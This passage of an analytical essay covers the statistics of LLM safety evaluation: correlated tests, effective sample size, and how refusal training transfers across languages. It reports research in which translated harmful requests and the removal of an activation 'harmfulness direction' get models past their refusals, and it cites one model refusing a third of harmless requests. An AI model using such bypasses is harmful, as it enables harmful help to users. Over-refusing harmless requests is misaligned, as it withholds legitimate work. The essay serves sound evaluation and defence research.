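Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with a known overall success rate of 58.6 per cent. They ran between 100 and 1,000 tests in each of four subdomains and gave every method the correct usage weights. Estimating each subdomain separately with a flat prior missed the true rate by 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.10 points for HiBayES and 0.44 to 1.22 points for HIP-LLM's set of priors. Partial pooling didn't improve accuracy here, but the 90 per cent intervals were five to seven points wide, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The results for ten times as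 many tests contain a mistake, because HIP-LLM's 90 per cent interval starts at 58.3 per cent and should contain its central estimates, which are between 57.8 and 58.0 per cent.

Other comparisons are more favourable to pooling. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses HiBayES, tested four ways of calculating uncertainty on question-answering and agent tasks. On the agent tasks, it found that hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early, also uses partial pooling, because stopping early leaves some items with many more tests than others. The US standards agency NIST found that a related family of models estimates uncertainty more efficiently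 than simpler methods when the model is well specified, but that these models rest on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

All of this evidence comes from groups that someone had tested. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical estimates also let evaluators generalise more confidently to new contexts, such as real-world deployment. That is true if the new context resembles the tested ones about as much as the tested ones resemble each other. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the data, the assessor has no reason to expect one group to differ from the rest. The assumption fails for tool use if the assessor already suspects that tool use is harder to make safe than chat.

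Medical researchers face the same decision in basket trials, which test one drug on patients who share a genetic change but have different diseases. *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* considers it justified to use data from other patients when researchers expect the drug to affect them and the subgroup similarly. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* includes methods that let a subgroup depart from the common pattern. An evaluator of language models could likewise allow some probability that a model's safety in tool use is unrelated to its safety in chat.

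### Why one slice cannot show how much slices differ

It would be convenient if the test results could settle the correlation. Results from a single slice can't. In the two-slice model, the probability of n clean tests on A is

s + (1 − s) × 0.99^n,

and φ does not appear in it. With s = 0.8 and 300 tests, the result is 81 per cent whether the slices are unrelated or identical. A clean result therefore leaves the assessor's beliefs about φ exactly where they were. An assessor who began at φ = 0.5 and one who began at φ = 0.9 will see the same 300 refusals and end up with probabilities of 0.894 and 0.969 for Yoruba, and more English tests won't bring them together.

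Partial pooling has the same problem. It treats a slice's failure rate as the average for its group plus the slice's own deviation from that average, and data from one slice show only the sum of the two. A low failure rate in English could mean that the model is safe in every language, or that it is much safer in English than in the others.

Even with a few slices tested, the answer depends heavily on the prior. If an assessor uses a flat, unbounded prior for the standard deviation between groups, the calculation needs at least three groups to yield a proper probability distribution. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular family of supposedly non-informative priors causes serious problems. For small numbers of groups, he recommended a half-t distribution, which favours modest differences but allows large ones.

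Doing without a prior doesn't solve the problem. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, note that with few groups, maximum-likelihood estimates of the variation between them are often degenerate; for instance, they may be zero. In a safety assessment, an estimate of zero would imply that all slices are alike when there is too little data to show that.

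Clean results on two slices would be only weak evidence of a high correlation between them. If the developer ran 300 tests on each, both would come out clean 66 per cent of the time at φ = 0 and 79 per cent of the time at φ = 0.9. The figures are close because two slices that were each probably safe to begin with will often both pass even if they are uncorrelated.

### Whether slices share a cause

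Data from one slice can't determine φ, so the case for a high value needs other grounds. The most natural argument is that the same thing makes the model safe in both slices. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the general idea in *Correlated coverage*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A domain has correlated coverage if an advanced agent that handles many of the domain's problems the way we want is likely to handle all of them that way.

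Yudkowsky's example is human reasoning about matters of fact. Evolution selected people for working out which plants were poisonous and who was plotting against them, yet their descendants discovered general relativity. He explains this by proposing that factual reasoning has something like a core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and update them on evidence. Brains that acquired enough of that core for one set of problems could apply it to others.

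He doubts that human values have such a core. An agent might decide 1,000 issues correctly, and those decisions might identify 12 things that people care about. The 1,001st issue could depend on a thirteenth that none of the earlier ones involved. In the chat example, a model that only answers typed requests never has to decide whether to obey instructions in someone else's email. If it is given access to an inbox, it will have to handle such instructions, and its record of refusing harmful requests may not help predict whether it obeys them.

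Yudkowsky therefore looks for narrower behaviours that might have a core, such as avoiding unnecessarily large effects on the world or letting people correct the system. If an agent gets 100 problems of this kind right, then another 1,000 without further adjustment, and its answers seem to come from a single core idea, he thinks that "maybe you're done".

An assessor who argues that tested and untested groups share a cause of safe behaviour has to show this for the particular behaviour being assessed. To refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, for example, a model must understand the request, recognise the harm and decline. Training might give it an understanding that works in every language but a habit of declining that it learned mostly from English examples. Evidence that the model translates Yoruba well supports only the claim that it understands the request.

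The probabilities of the steps in such an argument also multiply. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that each of the three steps works the same way in both languages, and treats the steps as independent. The probability that all three do is then 0.9³, or 0.73. If φ is 0.73, and separate causes determine whether each slice is safe in the remaining cases, certainty that English is safe raises the probability that Yoruba is safe from 0.80 to about 0.95. An assessor who considered only the understanding step would have used φ = 0.9 and reached 0.98, which leaves less than half as much doubt.

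Results from HIP-LLM seem to show that a model's scores can differ widely even between benchmarks that plausibly belong together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put two reading-comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, in the same domain because they draw on shared skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 per cent on BoolQ and 84 per cent on RACE-H, but GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on BoolQ and 55 per cent on RACE-H. Anyone who had tested GPT-4o only on BoolQ and expected a similar score on RACE-H would have been far too optimistic.

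The 55 per cent is doubtful, though. Luettgau and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same two benchmarks and reported no significant difference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RACE-H. Their other figures imply that Claude scored around 90 per cent on that benchmark. The low score may come from how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran or graded the test. Llama 3.3's results on the reworded insider-trading scenario are better evidence against assuming a shared cause, because whatever made it refuse the much shorter versions did not make it refuse the original.

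An assessor can check whether they believe in a shared cause by asking what they would conclude from a failure. If the correlation φ is 0.9, finding that English is unsafe would cut the probability that Yoruba is safe from 0.80 to 0.08. A developer might respond to a failed English test by fixing English and releasing the model in Yoruba as planned. A developer who would do that does not believe the correlation is 0.9, and so can't use that figure when the English test comes out clean.

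## Why many similar clean tests count as few

Correlation between test results lets an assessor learn about a model's safety in Yoruba from English tests, but it also makes tests redundant. If two prompts nearly always pass or fail together, the assessor learns little more from running both than from running one.

### The effective sample size

Suppose the developer has a clean result on 1,000 harmful requests, built from 10 templates with 100 prompts each. One template might ask how to commit a crime without getting caught, with a different crime in each prompt. Prompts from the same template form a *cluster*. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same cluster, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Assume that outcomes in different clusters are independent.

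With n independent prompts, the variance of the observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. In clusters of m, each prompt has m − 1 companions, and its covariance with each of them is ρp(1 − p). The variance therefore grows to

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information as the correlated tests actually run:

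effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 prompts are worth 1,000 / 30.7, or about 33 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 per cent to about 9 per cent. The same number of prompts is worth much more when it comes from more templates:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) | Rough 95% bound |
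|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 2 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 9% |

Writing more prompts from the same 10 templates hardly helps. Even with 10,000 prompts per template, the effective sample size is still about 33, because it cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ. At ρ = 1, each cluster counts as a single test.

Kaur applies this formula to attack prompts built from templates and calls it a first-order heuristic. It is only a heuristic because it matches the variance of the observed rate, whereas the bound after a clean result depends on the probability that every prompt passes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) likewise treats the formula as an approximation for variance, not an exact replacement for n. Even with ρ fixed at 0.3, the exact bound in the example depends on how the failures are spread over the templates. It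 is 9.5 per cent if some templates never fail and the rest all fail at the same rate, and about 3 per cent if failure rates vary smoothly from template to template, following a beta distribution.

The effective sample size also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* reports an experiment on documents in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer who grades replies for harmfulness from 0 to 10 therefore can't use the correlation between those grades to calculate a bound on severe failures. The relevant ρ is the correlation between whether one reply crosses the threshold for severe and whether another does.

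### How strongly test prompts are correlated

Early evidence that benchmark prompts are correlated comes from four tests of ability. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied ANLI, which tests logical inference; HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an event; CommonsenseQA; and a set of news articles to summarise. They ran 8 to 14 models on each benchmark, with 1,005 to 1,221 prompts. They recorded how each model did on every prompt, then measured how similar these records were across prompts. For comparison, they shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which keeps the model's average score but breaks any link between prompts.

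On three of the benchmarks, the real records fell into much clearer groups than the shuffled ones. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the real records scored between 0.52 and 0.61 and the shuffled ones between 0.21 and 0.29. On the news summaries the difference was small, 0.25 against 0.21. Several of the paper's significance tests found no significant difference, but some of them could not have detected one because they were based on the average agreement between prompts, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

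The correlations affected how the models compared. When Ailem and colleagues gave groups of similar prompts different weights, some models moved as many as five places in the rankings. With random weights, accuracy on the three question-answering benchmarks changed by up to 10 per cent, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time.

Similar wording explained the pattern only for the news summaries. On ANLI, human annotators' notes on why a model got a question wrong, such as failing to add up some numbers, were a better predictor. Prompts that look unrelated can therefore fail together because they need the same skill. A developer who clusters safety prompts by template or topic may miss these correlations and overestimate the effective sample size.

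None of this gives a value of ρ for a single model. Ailem and colleagues compared prompts across many models, and prompts that are hard for every model would produce some of the pattern they found.

Later work has measured ρ directly, though again on tasks other than safety. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates many questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.90, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error for a model with 75 per cent accuracy from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three best models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between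 answers to the same prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones.

The same problem affects the language models that many developers use to grade whether replies are safe. Some developers ask the grader several times to reduce errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. If a grader doesn't recognise a certain kind of unsafe reply, asking it again will rarely help.

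These values of ρ run from about 0.26 to over 0.9, so a developer shouldn't borrow one from another benchmark without a good reason.

### Clustered standard errors and why they fail on a clean result

The usual correction for correlated questions is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have long used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language models. The ordinary standard error measures how far an average score is likely to lie from the true average if all questions are independent. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

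clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (score of one − mean)(score of the other − mean).

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the scores for questions in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, it was 1.88 times as large. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's results on the same problem in two languages.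 The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent questions would have.

The formula doesn't work for a test without failures. Every score equals the mean, so the standard error is zero. The estimated failure rate would be 0 per cent with a margin of error of zero, whether the developer ran 10 prompts or 10,000. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem for the ordinary standard error and show that small samples make it unreliable even when some answers are wrong. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small data sets.

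The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), stays above zero when there are no failures, but n must be replaced with the effective sample size, which depends on ρ. The developer can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because without failures nobody can measure whether they occur together. The developer could estimate it from an earlier version of the model, or from a weaker model that fails on some of the same prompts, but would also have to assume that failures cluster in the new model as they did in the model used for the estimate.

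Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for clustered data, which replace a single value of ρ with a prior over many values. The model they use to simulate clustered results puts half of the prior probability on correlations above 0.59. This prior is fairly cautious, and it strongly influences the answer after a clean test because the data contain so little information about ρ.

### Testing more slices

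Adding slices to a test raises a similar problem to adding prompts. Suppose the developer tests K languages so thoroughly that their failure rates are known exactly, and wants to predict the rate in a language nobody has tested. As in the model of failure rates that vary by degree, the assessor's beliefs about the log-odds of failure follow a joint normal distribution. From here on, ρ is the correlation between the log-odds of any two languages, tested or untested. The share of the variance that remains for the untested language is

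1 − Kρ² / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

For K = 1 this is 1 − ρ², the result for two slices. As K grows, it falls towards 1 − ρ but never below it. The log-odds of each language are the sum of a part common to all languages, with a share ρ of the variance, and a part specific to that language, with a share 1 − ρ. Testing many languages reveals the common part almost exactly but nothing about the part specific to the untested language.

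Take ρ = 0.5 and the same starting beliefs as before, a central guess of 1 per cent for each language with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If every tested language turns out to have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the prediction for the untested one is:

| Languages tested | Share of variance left | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.05% to 16% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32% | 0.02% to 3.9% |
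| 5 | 0.58 | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.10% | 0.01% to 0.8% |

Even after testing an unlimited number of languages, the developer can't rule out a rate eight times as high in the next language as in all the others.

The first language removes a share ρ² of the variance, and all the later ones together remove at most another ρ − ρ². The later languages help most at ρ = 0.5, where they remove up to 25 per cent. They remove at most 9 per cent both at ρ = 0.9, where the first language removes 81 per cent, and at ρ = 0.1, where the first removes 1 per cent.

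These calculations hold ρ fixed, as the assessor must when only one language has been tested. But nearly identical failure rates across 20 languages would be good evidence that languages differ less than the assessor thought. A developer with results from that many slices can also use a method that doesn't require a value for the correlation.

### Counting slices instead of prompts

If the developer draws 20 languages at random from a long list and finds all of them safe, each language can count as one test. The rule for clean results then applies to languages instead of prompts. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of unsafe languages on the list is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. Lowering that bound to below 1 per cent would take clean results in 299 languages.

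This assumes that testing an unsafe language always reveals that it is unsafe. If an unsafe language fails on 1 per cent of requests, 300 independent prompts in that language have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and the bound rises only to 14.6 per cent. With 30 prompts per language, the chance is only 26 per cent and the bound rises to 53 per cent.

For a fixed number of prompts, it is better to test more languages less thoroughly. If the developer splits 6,000 prompts across 20 languages, with 300 each, the bound is 14.6 per cent. Splitting them across 200 languages, with 30 each, lowers the bound to 5.7 per cent, although 30 prompts are too few to support a claim about any one language.

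When the list is short, the developer can calculate the bound exactly. Suppose a product supports 40 languages, and a random 20 are tested and found safe. If five of the 40 were unsafe, the sample would have missed all five only about 2 per cent of the time, so the developer can rule out five or more. Four unsafe languages can't quite be ruled out. All four would be among the 20 untested languages, so up to one in five of those could be unsafe.

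The bound applies to the share of languages, not of users. To bound the share of traffic that comes in unsafe languages, the developer would have to draw each language with probability proportional to its traffic. Other kinds of slice can also be harder to list than languages. For example, there is no agreed list of the settings in which people might use a model with tools.

This bound doesn't hold for hand-picked slices, because the calculation assumes that unsafe slices are as likely to be chosen as safe ones. A developer usually tests languages for which it can find speakers to write prompts and grade replies. Those tend to be widely spoken languages with plenty of training data, where the model is probably safest. If only 20 of 100 languages were safe and the developer tested those 20, every test would be clean even though the other 80 languages were unsafe. Developers may also have trained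 the model on the languages they planned to test.

A developer can instead test the languages that seem most likely to fail. If those tests are clean, the other languages may well be even safer. But that conclusion rests on the developer's reasons for suspecting the languages it tested, not on the 14 per cent figure.

Clustered standard errors have the same limitation. The formula assumes that the evaluator draws clusters independently from a larger population. Miller treats each mathematics problem in MGSM as a cluster, so the standard error describes how the score might change with other problems in the same ten languages, but not how it might change in an eleventh language.

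### When more clean tests lower confidence

So far the assessor has had to choose a correlation between tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about whether the tests are correlated at all. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, a worst-case method that engineers also apply to self-driving vehicles.

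Their model describes a sequence of tests with two numbers. The failure rate is x, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability that n tests all pass is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of a clean record reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is greater than x, failures cluster, and so do passes. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − x for any number of tests. A system that fails on 1 per cent of inputs would then have a 99 per cent chance of passing 300 tests, or 3 million.

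Salako and Zhao prove that if the assessor gives any nonzero probability to positive correlation, the conservative confidence in the system eventually falls to zero as clean tests accumulate. In their examples, based on the target failure rate for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, this confidence rises to a peak and then declines.

A second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, gives a version that needs fewer beliefs and is easy to apply to the chat model. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and wants to know whether it is below 1 per cent. The assessor also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that test outcomes are positively correlated. The lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is:

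| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 83% |
| 100 | 91% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 45% |

The two columns are close at first. The second peaks after about 300 tests, and by 3,000 it has fallen well below the assessor's initial 80 per cent. This happens because a system with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, while an unsafe system whose tests all share one outcome still has a 99 per cent chance of passing them. As the clean record grows, the second possibility becomes more likely relative to the first.

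Salako and Zhao mention that tests could share an outcome because the grader never flags a failure or because every prompt is too easy. A very long run of passes can therefore be a sign that something is wrong with the test. The developer can check the grader by giving it replies known to be unsafe. If it catches them, that would justify a lower figure than 5 per cent.

The possibility that all the tests share one outcome also explains why, in the second paper, a few failures can eventually give more confidence than none. A failure among many passes rules out that possibility, so further passes can raise confidence towards certainty, although it may take a great many of them.

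The significance of the decline depends on what else the assessor believes. In the example, the least favourable prior assigns the whole 80 per cent to a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent. If the assessor could also defend a 40 per cent probability that the rate is at most 0.001 per cent, confidence after 3,000 clean tests would be 89 per cent instead of 45. If the 80 per cent were a probability that the system never fails, confidence would never decline and would level off at about 94 per cent. Salako and Zhao consider this possible for a simple reactor protection system, but they don't expect it of the machine-learning software in a self-driving car. This assumption would be hard to defend for a language model.

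Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certainly independent, the 99 per cent bound on the failure rate is 0.0047 per cent. If there is a 0.35 per cent probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 10 per cent, about 2,000 times as high.

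The statistical model only roughly fits tests of a chat model. It assumes that each outcome depends directly on the one before, which makes sense for a car driving one mile after another but less sense for prompts sent in separate sessions, where the order shouldn't matter. Outcomes for prompts from a shared template are correlated as a group. This difference disappears at λ = 1, the case that causes the decline, because every test then has the same outcome in any order.

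A conservative prior can require many more clean tests, even when the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, assume independence, so clean tests never lower confidence in their results. They calculate how many clean tests an assessor needs to be about 99 per cent sure that a system will handle the next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, needs 4,602. An assessor who keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges are set.

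## Whether safety carries over from one language to another

Researchers have more data on transfer between languages than between any other groups of inputs, because they can translate the same request into many languages and compare the replies. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained in *Jailbroken* why a model might refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. A model gets its abilities from pretraining on a huge and varied collection of text, but the safety training that teaches it to refuse uses a much narrower set of examples. The model may therefore be able to follow a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues call this *mismatched generalization* and warn that it could get worse in larger models, which have more abilities for safety training to cover.

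Developers had claimed that safety training generalises across languages, but Wei and colleagues advised caution about how far. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 supported that caution, finding that models that refused a harmful request in English often answered it in a language with little text online. Those models are out of date, but researchers can still test the explanation. If it is right, harmful answers should be most common in languages in which a model has had little safety training but which it knows well, since it can't give much help with anything in a language it barely knows.

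### The gap in 2026

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests from 335 risk categories in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A grading model gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because filters blocked every request before it reached them, so their scores don't measure the models themselves. For the other 12, the average over all four languages was 0.03 below the English score. Seven of them averaged lower than their English score, two averaged the same and three averaged slightly higher.

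This comparison understates the gap because the four-language average includes English. Without English, the average drop is about 0.04, and the largest, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is 0.16. English scores still predict scores in the other three languages fairly well. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the English score and the average for the other three is about 0.9, though it falls to about 0.6 without the safest and the least safe model. But all three languages have plenty of training data, and none of the 12 models came close to a clean result in English.

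Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested models in more languages, and some of those models had clean English results. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and blanked out the words that made each one harmful. They then translated these templates into 59 languages and filled the blanks with harmful terms. A grading model counted a reply as a failure only if it gave unsafe help.

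Three of the eight leading open models tested never failed on the 200 original English requests, which puts their English failure rates below about 1.5 per cent by the rule of three. On the translated requests, GPT-OSS-20B failed 0.4 per cent of the time, Apertus-v1.5-8B 1.9 per cent and Olmo-3.1-32B 13.7 per cent. Nothing in the English results set Olmo apart from the other two. GPT-OSS's low rate came partly from general caution, since it also refused 32 per cent of harmless requests built from the same templates.

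English was not always the safest language. Llama-3.3-70B failed on 13.0 per cent of the original English requests and 5.3 per cent of the translated ones. Gemma-4-31B's failure rate fell from 6.5 to 4.2 per cent after translation on HarmBench, but rose from 0.8 to 3.2 per cent on a second set of 500 requests.

These results allow a rough estimate of the slice correlation φ between English and translated requests. Four of the eight models were safe in English on HarmBench, where "safe" means an observed failure rate below 1 per cent. Two of those four were also safe in translation, while none of the four that were unsafe in English was. The correlation across models is therefore 0.58, and the second test set gives the same value. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only eight models, three of them from the Apertus family, but an assessor would still need a good reason to assume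 φ = 0.9.

The original and translated requests differ in wording as well as language, because Neuwinger and colleagues refilled the templates. For three smaller models they also report results on English requests rebuilt in the same way, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Model | English | Portuguese | Hindi | Yoruba | Lowest of 59 other languages | Highest of 59 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
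| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3% | 21.2% | 25.0% | 15.7% | 4.1% (Welsh) | 38.6% (Korean) |
| Apertus-8B | 5.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 4.8% (French) | 31.8% (Amharic) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 20.4% | 4.6% (Irish) | 30.9% (Nepali) |

Olmo failed least often in English, followed by Welsh, Armenian, Amharic and Georgian, and most often in Korean, Thai, Slovak and Arabic. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern if Olmo writes Korean much better than Welsh. Apertus was least safe in Amharic and Yoruba, which fits that explanation only if Apertus knows those languages better than Olmo does.

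### Training in some languages and testing in others

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained these three models to be safer, using refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones in 44 languages. They then tested the models in 60 languages, 16 of which had not appeared in the safety training. The average failure rates, leaving out English, were:

| Model | 43 trained languages, before and after | 16 untrained languages, before and after |
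|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

After training, the average failure rate was at most 1.2 percentage points higher in the untrained languages than in the trained ones. This is good evidence that refusal can carry over to languages outside the safety training, but there were exceptions that the averages don't show. Apertus still failed on 9.7 per cent of requests in Zulu and 6.9 per cent in Hausa, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent in the other 14 untrained languages. Even if the 16 untrained languages had been a random sample, two exceptions would be compatible with about a third of all languages being exceptions.

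Having a close relative among the trained languages was a poor predictor of how well the training carried over. Apertus failed on only 1.7 per cent of requests in Basque, which has no known relatives, and did worst in Zulu, which is related to Swahili, one of the trained languages. Still, several untrained languages have close relatives in the training set, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian, so the average may overstate how well the training carries over to more distant languages.

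Training in a language didn't guarantee safety in it either. Olmo's failure rate in Amharic, one of the trained languages, rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent after training. The helpful answers in the training data may have made Olmo better at writing Amharic, and so better at answering harmful requests in it. If so, its failure rate was low before training partly because it wrote Amharic poorly. A developer who finds few failures in a language the model barely knows should repeat the test when the model gets better at that language.

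These results all come from models that had safety training in dozens of languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for a guard model, a separate program that checks requests and replies for harm. The model was trained on nine languages and kept up its performance in languages it had not seen. Training on at least four languages clearly improved this transfer. A developer whose safety data are almost all in English can't assume that either result applies to their model.

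### Whether the model recognises the harm

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still does not refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, each with more than 1 per cent of the archive, but 43.9 per cent in the six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1 per cent. The low-resource languages included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

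The drop was smallest for Gemma, from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent. Joshi and colleagues had found the Gemma-2 models as safe in other languages as in English, but their data set covers nine widely used languages, and equal safety across those evidently doesn't extend to rarer ones.

However, a model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse nearly 80 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Neuwinger and colleagues found that it gave unsafe help on about 20 per cent. The two studies used different requests and graders, but many of the replies that neither refused nor gave unsafe help were probably too confused or irrelevant to be useful.

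To see whether the models recognised harm, Aziz and colleagues examined their *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". They then scored each new prompt for harmfulness by how far its activations lay in that direction. Removing this direction almost stopped Qwen from refusing harmful requests in the high-resource languages and cut refusals to below 15 per cent in the other two models.

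The same score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. When the researchers strengthened the direction, many of the refusals came back.

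Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations to decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove it. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. With this method, refusals of harmful requests in those languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 per cent.

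Calibrating the added classifier on one low-resource language often helped with another. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1, a score on which 1 is perfect, was 0.912 when the calibration and test languages were the same and 0.908 when they differed. The corresponding figures were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama. These scores describe only the classifier, so they don't show that a model which refuses harmful requests in Swahili will also refuse them in Yoruba.

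Even when the classifier correctly flagged a request as harmful, strengthening the direction didn't always produce a refusal. Flagged requests made up 68 per cent of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse. For Gemma the figure was only 6 per cent, which means the classifier had missed nearly all the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse.

In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which write out their reasoning before they reply, often in English even when the user writes in another language. On a set of harmful requests in six languages other than English, Qwen gave unsafe replies 16.09 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version of each request, the rate was almost the same, at 16.03 per cent. The same change lowered Gemma's rate from 8.41 to 7.99 per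 cent. Poorer reasoning about requests in other languages therefore can't explain much of the gap in safety between those languages and English.

Zhang and colleagues also counted replies that were unsafe even though a grading model had judged the reasoning safe. For Qwen, these made up less than 1 per cent of cases in English and 6.67 per cent in Nepali. Qwen's overall rate of unsafe replies in Nepali was 27.62 per cent, so most of the unsafe replies followed unsafe reasoning. But giving Qwen the English reasoning didn't lower the Nepali rate, which suggests that the reasoning had little influence on the reply.

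### Where the studies of mechanism disagree

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar measurement. They calculated the English refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations for unsafe and safe English prompts. They then calculated the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction each one contained.

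The main results cover Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. With literal translations, the share was below 10 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27 per cent for Swahili in Llama. In six combinations it was negative, meaning that harmful prompts lay slightly further towards the English "safe" side than harmless ones.

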